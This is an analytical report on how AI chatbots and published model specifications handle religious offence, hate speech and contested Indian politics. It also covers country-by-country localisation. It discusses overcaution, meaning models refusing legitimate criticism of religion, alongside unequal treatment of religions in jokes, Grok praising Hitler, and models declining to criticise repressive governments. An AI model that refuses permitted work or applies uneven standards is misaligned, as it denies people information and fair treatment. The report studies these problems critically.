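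India's information technology ministry has started testing models as well. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) presents the ministry's own six tests and the results for five open models. Sarvam-M, an Indian model, and Google's Gemma 2 tied for the best overall fairness score at 80 per cent. All five models refused every harmful request in English, Hindi, Tamil, Telugu and Bengali.

That perfect score is limited evidence of how well chatbots handle religious content. The requests concerned cybercrime, violence, fraud, drugs and child exploitation, and communal hatred was not a separate category. Every request called for a refusal, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100 per cent. The ministry did check for needless refusals in another test, about digital identity and payments, because such refusals can deny citizens information they are entitled to. A student who asks about a difficult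 verse in a scripture has the same interest in getting an answer.

### Recognising hatred and hurt

Many Indians mix Hindi and English in a single sentence, often in Latin letters. *DweshVaani* (Srivastava, 2025) tested whether models could detect religious hate speech in such text and identify the religion it targeted. The three models tuned for India (Sarvam, Indic-Gemma and Airavata) did worse than those from Meta, Google, OpenAI and Nvidia. The best performer was a version of Google's Gemma 2 that Srivastava had trained on explanations of why particular posts were hateful.

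Local training doesn't guarantee that a model will detect local hatred. Sarvam's larger model did well on the ministry's questions about Indian culture, but a model can answer questions about a festival correctly and still miss contempt for the people who celebrate it.

For *Mod-Guide*, a study in neighbouring Bangladesh, Das, Alam and colleagues (2026) worked with 22 members of two minority communities, Hindus and the Chakma, a mainly Buddhist Indigenous people. Together they collected 132 examples of insensitive speech in Bengali and explained why each one hurt. Much of it contained no slur. For example, a remark that worshipping idols is plainly wrong might seem ordinary to many Muslims but contemptuous to a Hindu.

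The researchers then built a tool that looked up relevant explanations before GPT-4 commented on a post. They had two experts check its facts and asked 15 people from majority and minority communities how useful the comments were. The explanations made the comments more accurate about context. Opinions of the comments' usefulness differed between ethnic groups but not between religious ones.

That last result is tentative because it rests on only 15 evaluators, and 22 contributors cannot represent two communities. The method is still promising for a chatbot that has to explain why a post causes offence. Using it to decide what the chatbot may write would be risky, since some of the 132 examples concern religious beliefs that other people may want to criticise.

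### AI images of Indian Muslims

The clearest evidence of misuse concerns AI-generated images and videos. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *AI-Generated Imagery and the New Frontier of Islamophobia in India* (2025) examined 1,326 that attacked Muslims. They came from 297 accounts posting in Hindi and English on X, Facebook and Instagram between May 2023 and May 2025.

Some images showed Muslims as snakes in skullcaps, an insult Bal Thackeray used in his 1987 campaign speech. Others promoted conspiracy theories, including one that Muslims were sabotaging railways, or made violence look charming by imitating the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Sexualised images of Muslim women drew the most interactions, at 6.7 million. Al Jazeera quotes Zenith Khan, who co-wrote the study, as saying that AI turns sexual fantasy into images "at speed and at no cost".

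The attention figure of 6.7 million must include views, because likes, comments and shares for the whole collection come to only about 2.7 million. X is far ahead of Instagram when views are counted, but Instagram comes first without them. The platforms received reports about 187 of the posts and had removed one by the time the study came out.

The researchers chose extremist accounts with large followings, so their collection cannot show how common such images are in India. They looked only for attacks on Muslims, which rules out a comparison with images attacking Hindus or Christians. Because they collected only published images, they also could not measure how many similar requests the image tools refused.

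The Center for the Study of Organized Hate thinks OpenAI probably sped up the trend by adding its image generator to ChatGPT in September 2023. The timing only weakly supports this, since the number of posts did not rise sharply until June 2024. The images are hard for developers to filter, because a request for a snake in a skullcap need not contain a hateful word, and a cheerful cartoon of a mob may pass a filter that detects blood.

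### What nobody has measured

No published test appears to have repeatedly asked current commercial models for jokes about Krishna, Jesus, Muhammad, Guru Nanak and the Buddha, using identical wording and several Indian languages. It is therefore still unclear whether the 2023 complaint applies to the chatbots Indians now use. The newest models in the studies above date from the first half of 2026, but the joke test used much older ones.

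The evidence on political answers has a similar gap. Developers run general tests of political bias, but no one seems to have published results for matched questions about Modi and Rahul Gandhi in Hindi or Tamil. Nor does anyone seem to have measured whether models assign blame for a riot differently when the victims are Hindu than when they are Muslim.

Evidence is also missing on requests where both refusing and helping can be wrong. A procession organiser may want a devotional chant or a threat, and an election speech may promise minorities equal treatment or ask for votes on religious grounds. Published tests have not established how often current models distinguish the acceptable requests from the harmful ones in Indian languages. A fact-checker who needs a hateful post translated would easily notice a refusal but could easily miss a translation that softened the insult. No study appears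 to have counted how often models do either.

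## What do published model specifications say about religion and contested politics?

OpenAI's Model Spec forbids hateful content about religious groups, and no user or operator can override the ban. But its rules on hatred, abuse and objectivity do not mention gods, prophets or scriptures, so a model has to work out whether a joke about Ganesha counts as an insult to Hindus. Anthropic has written fewer fixed rules and leaves more of these cases to the judgment of its Claude models.

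### OpenAI's rules and their ranks

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Spec (OpenAI, 2025) has five levels of authority. Nobody can override root rules, and only OpenAI can change system rules. Operators can change developer rules, and users can explicitly change user rules. Guidelines are the weakest level, and context can also override them.

Eight of the rules matter most for religion and politics:

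| Rule | Level |
|---|---|
| No hateful content about protected groups, including religious ones | Root |
| No praise or help for extremist agendas that promote violence | Root |
| Translate or edit sensitive text that the user supplies | Root |
| Apply the same standards in similar situations | Root |
| No gratuitous abuse of individuals | User |
| Take an objective point of view | User |
| Argue for any point on a spectrum of opinion when asked | User |
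| Do not avoid a topic because it is controversial | Guideline |

OpenAI's ban on hateful content covers slurs, insults and any language that demeans or dehumanises. In one example, a user asks for a list of reasons to put Christians in camps. The model should refuse, but can offer to discuss concerns about religion's role in public life. The ban exempts criticism, analysis and education. A user who asks for a sample of propaganda calling an ethnic group parasites should get one, as long as the model labels it as propaganda and explains the harm.

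OpenAI has a separate rule for text that a user supplies. The model should translate, summarise or correct such text, even if it would not be allowed to write the text itself, provided it adds nothing harmful. The rule covers "sensitive content", the heading under which OpenAI places its ban on hatred, so a fact-checker can ask for a translation of a hateful post. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the text and could process it with simpler tools.

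That reasoning is convincing for the fact-checker but less so for an agitator whose anti-Muslim leaflet exists only in Marathi, because a fluent Tamil version would reach people who could not read the original. The rule also covers grammar, so the agitator could ask the model to tidy up a badly written leaflet. Other root rules would stop the model if the agitator revealed a plan to commit a crime, but a careful agitator would not mention one. OpenAI's examples, a question about buying cannabis and a list of former students, do not settle either case.

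Under the rule on objectivity, the model should answer factual questions from evidence. On most moral questions it should describe the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance, though it should say plainly that genocide and slavery are wrong. It should give competing views attention in proportion to their "level of acceptance and evidential support". Those two measures can conflict in religious history. Many Hindus accept that Ram was born at the disputed site in Ayodhya, but the Supreme Court did not rule that he was. A model can report the belief as a belief and then describe what the court found, but the rule does not spell out this approach.

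OpenAI also asks for cultural context and respect when the model describes "less mainstream cultural, religious, or political traditions". Its example is the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. The bad answer says modern courts should probably replace jirgas. The good answer explains why people value them and notes that some rulings have been criticised on human rights grounds, so the model can be respectful and still report criticism. But "less mainstream" means different things in different countries. A model that applied the American meaning everywhere would take special care with Hindu customs in India, even though most Indians are Hindu, and might take less care with the customs of a small tribal religion it barely recognised.

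Users can ask for one side of an argument. OpenAI thinks the model should argue that Stalin was a good leader if asked, while noting the millions of deaths. A student who wants an essay against the caste rules in the Laws of Manu, an ancient Hindu legal text, should therefore get one. Operators can also choose a side, and their users may not know it. In another of OpenAI's examples, an operator tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. A political party could similarly build a chatbot that defends its record, subject to OpenAI's policies against deception.

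OpenAI supports its rule "No topic is off limits" with a strong argument that refusing to discuss a polarising event "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". Its example is a question about the 1989 massacre around Tiananmen Square, which a model should answer directly. But the rule is only a guideline, so context can override it without an explicit instruction. This lets a recipe app's chatbot avoid the Gujarat riots. However, a model might also infer from the tone of a conversation that a user would prefer not to hear about the riots, and leave them out of an answer where they belong.

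### What changed in October 2026

*OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026), an article on a Japanese news site, compares the 29 October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec with the August version. OpenAI kept the five levels of authority, but it removed the headings that covered hatred and objectivity, "Stay in bounds" and "Seek the truth together", and now arranges its rules under five values. Mowshowitz also compared the two versions and found no change in OpenAI's "red lines", its commitments against the gravest uses of its models, including persecution.

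The model should still depart from objectivity only when explicitly asked. According to Newsroom America, it should not adopt a perspective just because it infers that people want to hear it. This rule matters more as chatbots draw on past conversations. If a user has often asked for poems praising the BJP, the model should still answer a question about the Gujarat riots based on the evidence. Under a new section on context, the model should also distinguish what a user has said from what it has inferred.

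According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August revision had already clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. For example, a user might ask why the Supreme Court found that Muslims had demolished a temple to build the Babri Masjid. The court made no such finding, and a good answer would begin by saying so.

The October change most relevant to religious offence is a new default that the model should follow the social and professional norms of the setting. 日本時事新聞 explains that OpenAI put it under the value "Act with care" because a model's work affects people other than the user, including those who appear in it and those who later rely on it.

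Those norms are fairly clear in a newsroom or a temple trust's office, but in a town where Hindus and Muslims share a street, residents may disagree about them. Some norms are also unjust. Custom has kept Dalits out of many Indian temples, and a model that deferred to it would not help an activist write a leaflet against the exclusion. Because the rule is a default, the activist can presumably set it aside. Someone who wants to frighten the neighbours can presumably do the same, and then only the firmer rules would protect those neighbours.

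The new version also warns the model against giving an unwanted lecture when a user asks for help. This warning seems to allow a sentence about legal risk below the Ganesha verse, but not three paragraphs on religious tolerance.

### Does insulting a god insult its worshippers?

OpenAI's rules do not clearly distinguish, as Waldron does, between attacking people and attacking what they believe. The ban on hateful content covers "protected groups", and the list in brackets after that phrase includes "religion". OpenAI probably means people who share a religion, since its example concerns Christians. But a rater could take the wording to protect the religion itself, in which case an insult to Hinduism would break a rule that nobody can override.

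Another of OpenAI's examples adds to the doubt. A user asks for a paragraph arguing that conversion therapy, which tries to change people's sexual orientation or gender identity, is harmful. The model should write it, and OpenAI's sample answer ends by saying that the criticism is "not a condemnation of any religion or group". This disclaimer helps a reformer who opposes a particular practice, such as keeping women out of a shrine. It is less helpful to someone who has left a strict sect and wants to condemn all of it, because it suggests that condemning a religion would be wrong.

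The ranking of the rules makes this ambiguity more serious. The permission to argue any viewpoint is a user-level rule and ranks below the ban on hateful content, so a model that classes an attack on a scripture as hateful must refuse to write it. When two root-level rules conflict, OpenAI tells the model to default to inaction, which in a chat usually means refusing. A model that interprets the ban too broadly will therefore refuse a lot of legitimate criticism, and users will be unable to override those refusals.

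On the more natural reading, the model should write the verse about Ganesha's fees. The verse compares a god to a corrupt clerk and does not mention Hindus, so the ban on hateful content does not apply. The rule against abuse protects individuals. Even if a god counted as an individual, users can explicitly ask for mockery. OpenAI also tells the model to help with creative work without imposing an objective point of view.

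If the next user asks for a similar verse about Muhammad, the fairness rule requires the model to apply "the same reasoning and standards across similar situations". In January 2023, ChatGPT would joke about Krishna but not Muhammad. That looks like a breach of this root rule, though OpenAI had not yet published a Spec. But OpenAI wrote the rule mainly for decisions about people. In its example, Mike and Maria submit the same proof of Pythagoras' theorem and should get the same mark.

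Comparing two religions is harder than comparing two copies of a proof, because religions differ in ways that might justify treating them differently. A defender of unequal treatment could point out that Hindus themselves joke about Ganesha's appetite, while many Muslims experience any mockery of the Prophet as a moral injury. But refusing to joke about the Prophet for that reason would again give offended people a heckler's veto, and the fairness rule doesn't specify which differences between religions count.

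The user's stated purpose can change the result. OpenAI tells the model to refuse help with illicit behaviour when a user reveals an illicit intention, and Mowshowitz notes that the October 2026 text puts more emphasis on using root rules to prevent violations of "applicable laws". If a student in Pune adds that the verse is meant to make devotees weep with rage, that purpose is close to the offence in section 299. Whether the model must then refuse depends on whether Indian law counts as applicable, which is partly a question about localisation. If the student gives no purpose, the model should assume a good one. The October 2025 version forbids the model from asking about a user's intentions to decide whether to refuse.

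### Slogans and speeches

The organiser of a procession for Ram Navami, the festival of Ram's birth, might ask a model for ten slogans. OpenAI's rules are clear in the extreme cases, where the model can write slogans praising Ram but cannot write one that calls Muslims vermin or tells marchers to burn Muslim-owned shops.

The slogan "Jai Shri Ram" ("victory to Lord Ram") is a harder case. Many Hindus use it as an ordinary expression of devotion, but mobs have also forced Muslims to chant it while beating them. The words don't name another group or insult anyone, so a model that considers only the wording will include the slogan. That is the right answer for most processions, but the slogan may be a threat if the marchers plan to stop outside a mosque during prayers and shout it at the people inside.

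The root rule on preventing imminent harm could apply to such a plan, but OpenAI illustrates it with gas leaks, chainsaws and a stranger outside the user's home. A model would have to extend the rule to a crowd without any guidance on what makes a chant dangerous. The new default on social norms may help, since it directs attention to other people the text will affect, including those who live along the route. The model could ask where the procession will go so that it can suggest suitable slogans. Asking about the event rather than the organiser's motives seems compatible with the rule against questioning a user's intentions.

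Since February 2025 the Spec has allowed general campaign speeches but barred political persuasion tailored to specific individuals or demographic groups. A speech that asks Hindus to vote for a candidate because they share a religion appears to break this rule, and Indian election law forbids it too. But a speech promising job quotas to Christian Dalits is also tailored to a group, even though it makes an ordinary policy promise. A strict reading of the rule would block both speeches, the outcome that worried the dissenting judges in 2017.

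### What other developers have published

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's document, which the company calls a constitution, contains a short list of absolute prohibitions, covering matters such as biological weapons and child sexual abuse. Hateful content is not on the list, so Claude has to weigh it against considerations such as creative expression and political and religious freedom. This gives Claude more discretion than OpenAI's models have, but no fixed rule guarantees that it will refuse to write the leaflet about vermin.

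On contested politics, Anthropic compares Claude's role to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant. By default, Claude should give balanced information, use neutral terms and keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself. It should also be willing to make the best case for views it does not hold, in terms their supporters would accept. Operators can adjust these defaults. Anthropic also warns that Claude should not use balance as an excuse to be vague where the evidence is clear.

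Under the constitution's discussion of honesty, Claude can explain what a religious teaching means to believers without endorsing it. If someone asks why Shia Muslims mourn at Muharram, Claude can answer from within the tradition, with no disclaimer about whether its claims are true. This principle doesn't cover mockery, which is left to judgment. Anthropic suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the reply that would work best across all of them. Most people asking for the Ganesha verse would want a joke, and a few might want to provoke a neighbour. Claude should write it because it would do little harm even if someone used it to provoke.

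THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that Microsoft's draft code, published in September 2026, instead ranks human control above a model's capability and autonomy, and requires a model to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. Prioritising human control helps little with the procession, because the organiser giving the instructions is human.

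Google's guidelines for its Gemini app, published in 2024, explicitly stated the aim of avoiding "real-world harm or offense". The specific bans concerned people, and included calls for violence against groups and language that dehumanises them. Taken literally, the general aim would count against almost any joke about a prophet, but the bans would permit most of them. A rater would find little in the text to help choose between the two.

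In August 2025 Reuters reported on leaked internal standards that let Meta's chatbots write statements demeaning people on the basis of protected characteristics, within certain limits. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Users could not have known about this permission before the leak, which is a good argument for publishing even an imperfect spec.

### Rules or judgment?

Mowshowitz sees the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and Claude's constitution as emphasizing character and virtue. He thinks the October revision may have widened the difference. Both companies use rules and judgment, but they disagree about how much of each a model needs.

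OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* defends the ranking of instructions by arguing that OpenAI should not decide moral questions for everyone. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own idea of the social good, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This argument has some force in India, where few people would want a company in San Francisco to decide which temple customs deserve criticism. But writing rules also involves moral decisions, such as OpenAI's choice to put rules on hatred of religious groups at the root level and rules on abuse of individuals at the user level.

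Anthropic argues that no list of rules can foresee every situation, and that a rigid rule can teach a model broader lessons than intended. For example, a model trained to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional, even when this is not in the person's interest, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to. A flat ban on jokes about prophets could similarly make a model evasive whenever someone asks about Islam.

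A short instruction can also contribute to offensive output. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. In its explanation, xAI cited several instructions, including one that described the chatbot as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The instruction did not define offence or distinguish insulting a belief from degrading a people.

The procession shows why models need judgment. Nobody could write a rule for every chant, festival and street in India, and a list of forbidden slogans would soon be out of date. But jokes about gods and prophets show the danger of relying on judgment alone. The models in Kim and colleagues' joke test had apparently learned to rank groups, and because that ranking is unwritten, Indian users have no wording to object to. If a written rule requires equal treatment, they can at least show that a model broke it.

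Models do not always follow their published specifications. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4o followed the company's Model Spec 72 per cent of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89 per cent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 per cent. These are overall figures, and a model could do better or worse on religion.

In a passage of the October 2026 Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model which follows instructions only literally will fail in cases nobody anticipated, while one that privately decides what people "really" want may become paternalistic. For example, if a devout user asked for the strongest objections to a scripture, a paternalistic model might offer reassurance instead because it judged that to be kinder. OpenAI's solution is for the model to point out consequences the user may have overlooked and let the user decide.

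For religion, fixed rules work best where the text itself contains the evidence. It usually does when the question is whom a verse attacks or whether a model's answers to matched requests differ. Judgment is better suited to circumstances such as the crowd at a procession, its route and the mood of the town. A rule can require the model to consider these circumstances, even though it can't describe them in advance.

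Both approaches depend on good examples, because raters and models use them to learn what a general phrase means. Developers are still working out how to write specs well, and Kembery and colleagues list eight open problems. OpenAI explained its rules on hatred, abuse and fairness with examples about flatmate advertisements in Brooklyn, a balding professor, and two students with the same proof. A rater who has to judge a joke about Muhammad can learn something from each of these, but none shows whether an insult to a prophet counts as an insult to Muslims.

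## Should the rules be the same in every country?

Students in Pune, Berlin and Jakarta can ask the same chatbot for the verse about Ganesha's fees, but they live under different laws on insulting religion. If a developer applies one rule everywhere, it may export American assumptions and misread words that have a local meaning, but if it writes a rule for each country, it may end up following whoever holds power there. Tone and vocabulary can vary between countries without much harm, but an account of who died in a riot should stay the same. It is harder to decide whether the rule on jokes should vary, because a model must either write the joke or decline.

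### Five designs

Localisation means changing a model's behaviour to fit a country's language, customs or law. Developers can handle it in five broad ways, some of which they can combine.

One option is for the developer to train the model on a single set of rules that applies wherever the user lives. This is easy to test. If people in Delhi and Denver repeatedly send the same request in the same language, any consistent difference between the answers is a fault.

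A common minimum with local defaults keeps some rules the same everywhere, such as a ban on dehumanising people, and sets defaults for others by country. The developer can put a country's defaults in the model's standing instructions. In India, the model might count in lakhs (units of 100,000) and assume that the user knows who Ganesha is, and the user could change either default. OpenAI's Spec already combines fixed rules with adjustable defaults, but it doesn't set those defaults by country.

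Under withholding by country, a developer leaves the model unchanged but blocks particular content for users in a country whose law requires it, and tells them so. Platforms have long done this, as when Twitter hid The Caravan's account from users in India. A chatbot developer would infer the user's location from their account or internet address, then apply a filter or an extra instruction. Users can get round this with software that makes them appear to be in another country.

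Developers can also leave the choice to users and operators, whatever the user's country. A devout user can ask for reverence, a sceptic can ask for jokes, and a temple trust can set the tone of its own chatbot.

Finally, a country can have its own model. Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* describes a planned version for the United Arab Emirates that would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. One person who worked on the project said the Emirates hoped its answers would be consistent with the monarchy's political line. To save money, OpenAI is giving an existing model extra training instead of building a new one, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products*. Alongside this version, OpenAI plans to keep the global ChatGPT available in the Emirates, adapt it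 by withholding content that Emirati law prohibits, and notify users.

### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI published its policy on localisation, *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*, on 6 February 2026. The company says governments consistently ask for AI they can build with OpenAI, not just a system translated into their language. It was already testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that uses local curricula and teaching methods.

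Some of the policy's limits apply to every use of OpenAI's models, including use by governments. The models must not enable persecution, terrorism or mass surveillance, and nobody may use them to manipulate people on a large scale or erode participation in civic life.

OpenAI makes further promises about products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. Localisation can affect the language or tone of these products, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires OpenAI to leave something out, the company must say in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why, without revealing that information. It must also identify anything it has added to the answer.

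If a user in Ahmedabad asks about the violence of 2002, a localised ChatGPT could answer in Gujarati and skip explaining where Godhra is, but it could not leave out the number of Muslims killed or the Supreme Court's ruling on the alleged conspiracy. The promise about balance also rules out an answer that spends five paragraphs on the train fire and one on the killings that followed, even if every sentence is true.

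Tone and substance are harder to separate when people disagree about what to call something. In 2024, the body that writes India's national school textbooks removed the name "Babri Masjid" from a politics textbook and called the mosque a "three-domed structure". The new phrase describes the building accurately, but a pupil who learned only that phrase might not realise that the crowd in 1992 had demolished a mosque. An Indian counterpart to the Estonian pilot would presumably draw on such textbooks. Because the choice of words can change the substance, a sensible reading of OpenAI's promise would require the model to use the mosque's name.

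OpenAI can also change ChatGPT's behaviour through system messages, which are instructions the company itself adds to a conversation. In March 2026 OpenAI committed never to use them to intentionally compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. Because the commitment covers only intentional compromises, a badly drafted instruction about Indian customs could still bias answers by accident without breaking it.

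### The exception for legal compliance

The February policy looks firmer than the rule behind it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) promises that localisation in the company's consumer products should never override any principle above the guideline level, "except as it relates to legal compliance". The matching sentence in the February policy leaves out this exception, although the promise to disclose legal omissions implies that there will be some. The exception is part of the red-line principles, which Mowshowitz found unchanged in October 2026.

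An exception for legal compliance is broader in countries whose laws restrict more speech. In the United States, it would hardly affect religious satire, because the constitution protects such satire. In India, it could cover the criminal law on religious insult, takedown notices and perhaps even ministry advisories.

OpenAI tells its models to follow "applicable" law, which may depend on where the user and the operator are. A narrow reading covers only laws and orders that bind the service itself. The model should then write the Ganesha verse in India, because no Indian law forbids a chatbot to write it. A broad reading covers any law the user might break by publishing the answer, and a cautious company could refuse almost any joke that might lead to a police complaint. If the user is in Berlin and the operator is in Mumbai, the broad reading could also subject the user to both countries'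 restrictions. The narrow reading is better because the user can decide whether to publish the verse and may never do so.

OpenAI says its models will comply with local law only as far as its red-line principles allow, and will still provide safety-critical information where those principles require it. During a riot, a model should therefore tell a family how to find a hospital, even if local rules restrict discussion of the violence.

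Disclosing an omission doesn't make an answer fully balanced. Suppose a court orders the removal of certain allegations against a minister. ChatGPT could report the minister's defence and add that it had left out allegations about a public official because of a court order. The reader would know that something was missing and could look elsewhere, but would still have read only the minister's side. A notice that cited only "legal reasons" would be much less useful.

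Indian law may also make disclosure difficult. The 2009 rules on blocking orders require strict confidentiality about requests and the action taken on them. A developer could probably still name the type of content and cite Indian law in general terms, but it might not be allowed to identify the order.

The Spec also lets localisation override guidelines, including "No topic is off limits", even when no law requires it. The rule on objectivity forbids omissions that would undermine a user's ability to form an opinion, so it should prevent a localised ChatGPT from avoiding the Gujarat violence altogether. But OpenAI would do better to rank "No topic is off limits" above a guideline.

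The other gap is that OpenAI encourages but doesn't require operators and the administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow its consumer promises. It reasons that users can always turn to the ordinary ChatGPT. That works for an adult who dislikes a party's campaign chatbot, but less well for a pupil whose school has chosen the chatbot. This matters for the Estonian pilot, which is part of OpenAI's education product.

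### A standard most countries have accepted

A developer that wants one rule for every country could take it from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty adopted in 1966. More than 170 countries have joined it, including India, the United States, Germany and Indonesia.

Article 19 protects the freedom to seek, receive and share ideas "regardless of frontiers". States may restrict it only through clear laws that are necessary for a listed purpose, such as protecting public order, public morals or the rights of others. Article 20 requires states to prohibit advocacy of religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. George argues that the two articles together protect a right to offend while requiring a ban on incitement, and notes that protecting religious feelings is not among the permitted reasons for restricting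 speech.

A state could still try to defend a blasphemy law as protecting morals or public order. But the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, concluded in its General Comment 34 (2011) that laws against showing disrespect for a religion are incompatible with the covenant, unless the speech amounts to incitement under Article 20. Even then, the law must not favour one religion over another or believers over non-believers, and states must not use it to punish criticism of religious leaders or doctrine.

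India's law against malicious insult is broader than this, because it does not require incitement. The committee's general comments are influential but don't bind states the way the treaty does. When India joined in 1979, it declared that it would apply the covenant's limits on speech in line with Article 19 of its own constitution. The United States made a reservation refusing to restrict speech under the covenant's Article 20 if the US constitution protects that speech. Both countries thus accepted the covenant but kept their own law where the two conflict.

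To clarify what counts as incitement, experts convened by the United Nations human rights office adopted the Rabat Plan of Action in 2012. It sets out six factors for deciding whether speech is serious enough to be a crime:

| Factor | What a court asks | What a chatbot can usually tell |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Were relations between the groups already tense? | Something, if it can search the news |
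| Speaker | How much influence did the speaker have over the audience? | Only what the user reveals |
| Intent | Did the speaker mean to turn the audience against a group? | What the user reveals or the request implies |
| Content and form | How direct and provocative were the words? | A great deal |
| Extent | How widely did the words spread, and by what means? | Only the user's plans, since nobody has published the text |
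| Likelihood | How probable and how close was the harm? | A rough estimate |

The six factors resemble those the Indian Supreme Court used in Amish Devgan's case, so an Indian developer would find them familiar. But three depend heavily on facts that only the user knows.

The experts also designed the Rabat test for criminal punishment and deliberately set a high threshold. A state should hesitate before jailing someone for calling a saint's devotees vermin if nobody was likely to act on it. A developer can still have its model refuse to write a leaflet that says this, because the user remains free to write it. The Rabat factors therefore help a model recognise the most dangerous requests, but they don't determine when it should start refusing.

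General Comment 34 is more useful as a limit on refusals. If states must not punish criticism of doctrine, a developer has little reason to make a model refuse to write it. The comment also objects to laws that punish opinions about historical facts. Germany nonetheless bans Holocaust denial, so even established democracies don't follow the committee on every point.

### Europe lets countries differ

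The European Court of Human Rights, which hears cases from 46 countries, is more flexible. It gives national authorities a "margin of appreciation", meaning some freedom to decide what their own society needs, subject to the court's review. The margin is wide in cases about attacks on religious feelings, because the court sees no single European view of religion's place in society.

In 1985 the Otto-Preminger-Institut, an arts association in Innsbruck, Austria, planned to show *Das Liebeskonzil*, a film in which a senile God and a feeble-minded Jesus conspire with the Devil to punish humanity with syphilis. The association advertised the film's content and excluded anyone under 17. The local Catholic diocese complained, and the authorities seized the film before the first public showing. In 1994 the European Court of Human Rights upheld the seizure by six votes to three. The majority noted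 that 87 per cent of people in the region were Catholic and accepted that the authorities had acted to keep religious peace. The dissenters stressed that only adults who had chosen to see the film would have seen it.

*E.S. v. Austria* (2018) concerned a minority religion. A woman giving seminars at an institute linked to the right-wing Freedom Party had discussed Muhammad's marriage to Aisha, who was a child according to some traditional accounts, and suggested he was a paedophile. An Austrian court fined her €480 for disparaging religious doctrines. The European court ruled unanimously that the fine did not violate her freedom of expression. It accepted the Austrian courts' view that she had made a value judgment without enough factual basis and had not tried to contribute to an objective debate.

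The two rulings are the best legal support for letting rules differ between countries, because they came from judges committed to free speech and protected Muslims as well as Catholics. But the margin the court allows countries has limits. In *Sekmadienis v. Lithuania* (2018), the court ruled for a clothing company that Lithuania had fined over advertisements featuring Jesus and Mary. Lithuania had argued that the advertisements offended its Catholic majority, and the court replied that a minority's rights could not depend on the majority's approval. In 2022 it also ruled for a Polish pop singer whose country had fined her for saying that the people who wrote the Bible had been drinking wine and smoking weed.

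The Human Rights Committee's General Comment 34 says that the scope of freedom of expression does not depend on a margin of appreciation. A developer can't follow both the Committee and the European Court of Human Rights, but it doesn't have to settle their disagreement, because the European doctrine concerns what a state may do. The doctrine lets Austria punish certain insults even if a neighbouring country doesn't, but it gives no such discretion to a company in San Francisco acting on guesses about what Austrians would find upsetting.

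### The case against one rule

A single rule for every country is likely to reflect the assumptions of whoever wrote it. OpenAI's ban on hateful content gives race, religion, gender, sexual orientation and disability as examples of protected characteristics, followed by "etc." The list omits caste, which is one of the main grounds on which Indians degrade one another. A rater in Bengaluru would probably include caste anyway, but a rater in California might not think of it. The omission suggests that the rule's writers had American categories in mind.

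Words and symbols also mean different things in different places. For Hindus, Buddhists and Jains the swastika is a sign of good fortune, and many Indian families draw it at Diwali. A model that had learned only the Nazi meaning might refuse to help a family in Surat with a greeting card that includes one. A single rule telling the model to consider context can in principle handle this, but developers are likely to notice such errors sooner in the countries they know best.

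The danger posed by the same content also varies from place to place. A rumour about a dead cow could lead to a killing in one tense district but only puzzle people in another country. A rule strict enough for that district would needlessly restrict everyone else, while a looser one might get someone killed there.

The best argument for local rules is that democracies disagree about speech for reasons deep in their histories, and a company like OpenAI has no obvious authority to settle the matter for India. Indians can't vote out its managers as they can legislators who write a bad speech law. Even neighbouring democracies disagree about what to allow. George gives the example of cross-burning outside a non-White family's home, which Canada has prosecuted and the United States has protected.

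A single rule for every country would export a company's caution more than American norms. American law protects most hate speech, while OpenAI's models must refuse to write it anywhere. The argument from democracy gives developers a reason to obey laws that elected legislators have passed, but not to adopt an official's advice or their own impression of Indian taste.

### The case against local rules

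A developer that wants to respect Indian values first has to decide which Indians to ask. A national average would reflect the Hindu majority, as the Austrian court's figure reflected the Catholic majority in Innsbruck, and would fit Punjab and Kashmir badly. Asking the government is easier but gives a different answer. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, says in The Preamble's *The Myth of “Democratic AI”* that "you can't conflate governments and humans" and that human rights belong to humans.

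Minorities within a country have the most to lose if country-specific rules go wrong. Just Security warns that in authoritarian countries, models developed under government oversight may build in censorship and reinforce the repression of minorities. India is a democracy with independent courts, so the warning applies less directly. But a national model trained to respect official sensibilities could still be most helpful to people who already have political power.

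Local rules also work badly for migrants. About 18 million people born in India lived abroad in 2020, according to the United Nations. A Sikh in Toronto whose family fled Delhi in 1984 may want to discuss that year's massacres with a cousin who still lives in Delhi. If the two get different accounts from the same chatbot, each may think the other is lying.

Online maps can present the same facts differently in different countries. Indian law makes it a crime to publish a map of India that departs from the official one. Google Maps therefore shows users in India a solid border around all of Kashmir, while users elsewhere see dotted lines marking a dispute. Even if the border is wrong, everyone in the country at least sees the same one, and people can compare screenshots. A chatbot's account of Ayodhya, however, could differ in emphasis from one private conversation to the next, and few users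 would notice.

Restrictions may also spread beyond the country that imposed them. In July 2026 the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* reported that widely used models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI were significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict speech. The researchers asked ten models for satirical poems and protest flyers about leaders and governments in ten countries. Five of the countries enforce laws against criticising the authorities, and the other five have no such laws or don't enforce them. The Oversight Board's *An Export We Don't Want* explains that the models ran mainly on computers in the United States and that the researchers sent the requests from an Australian internet address. No foreign law therefore required the models to refuse the requests.

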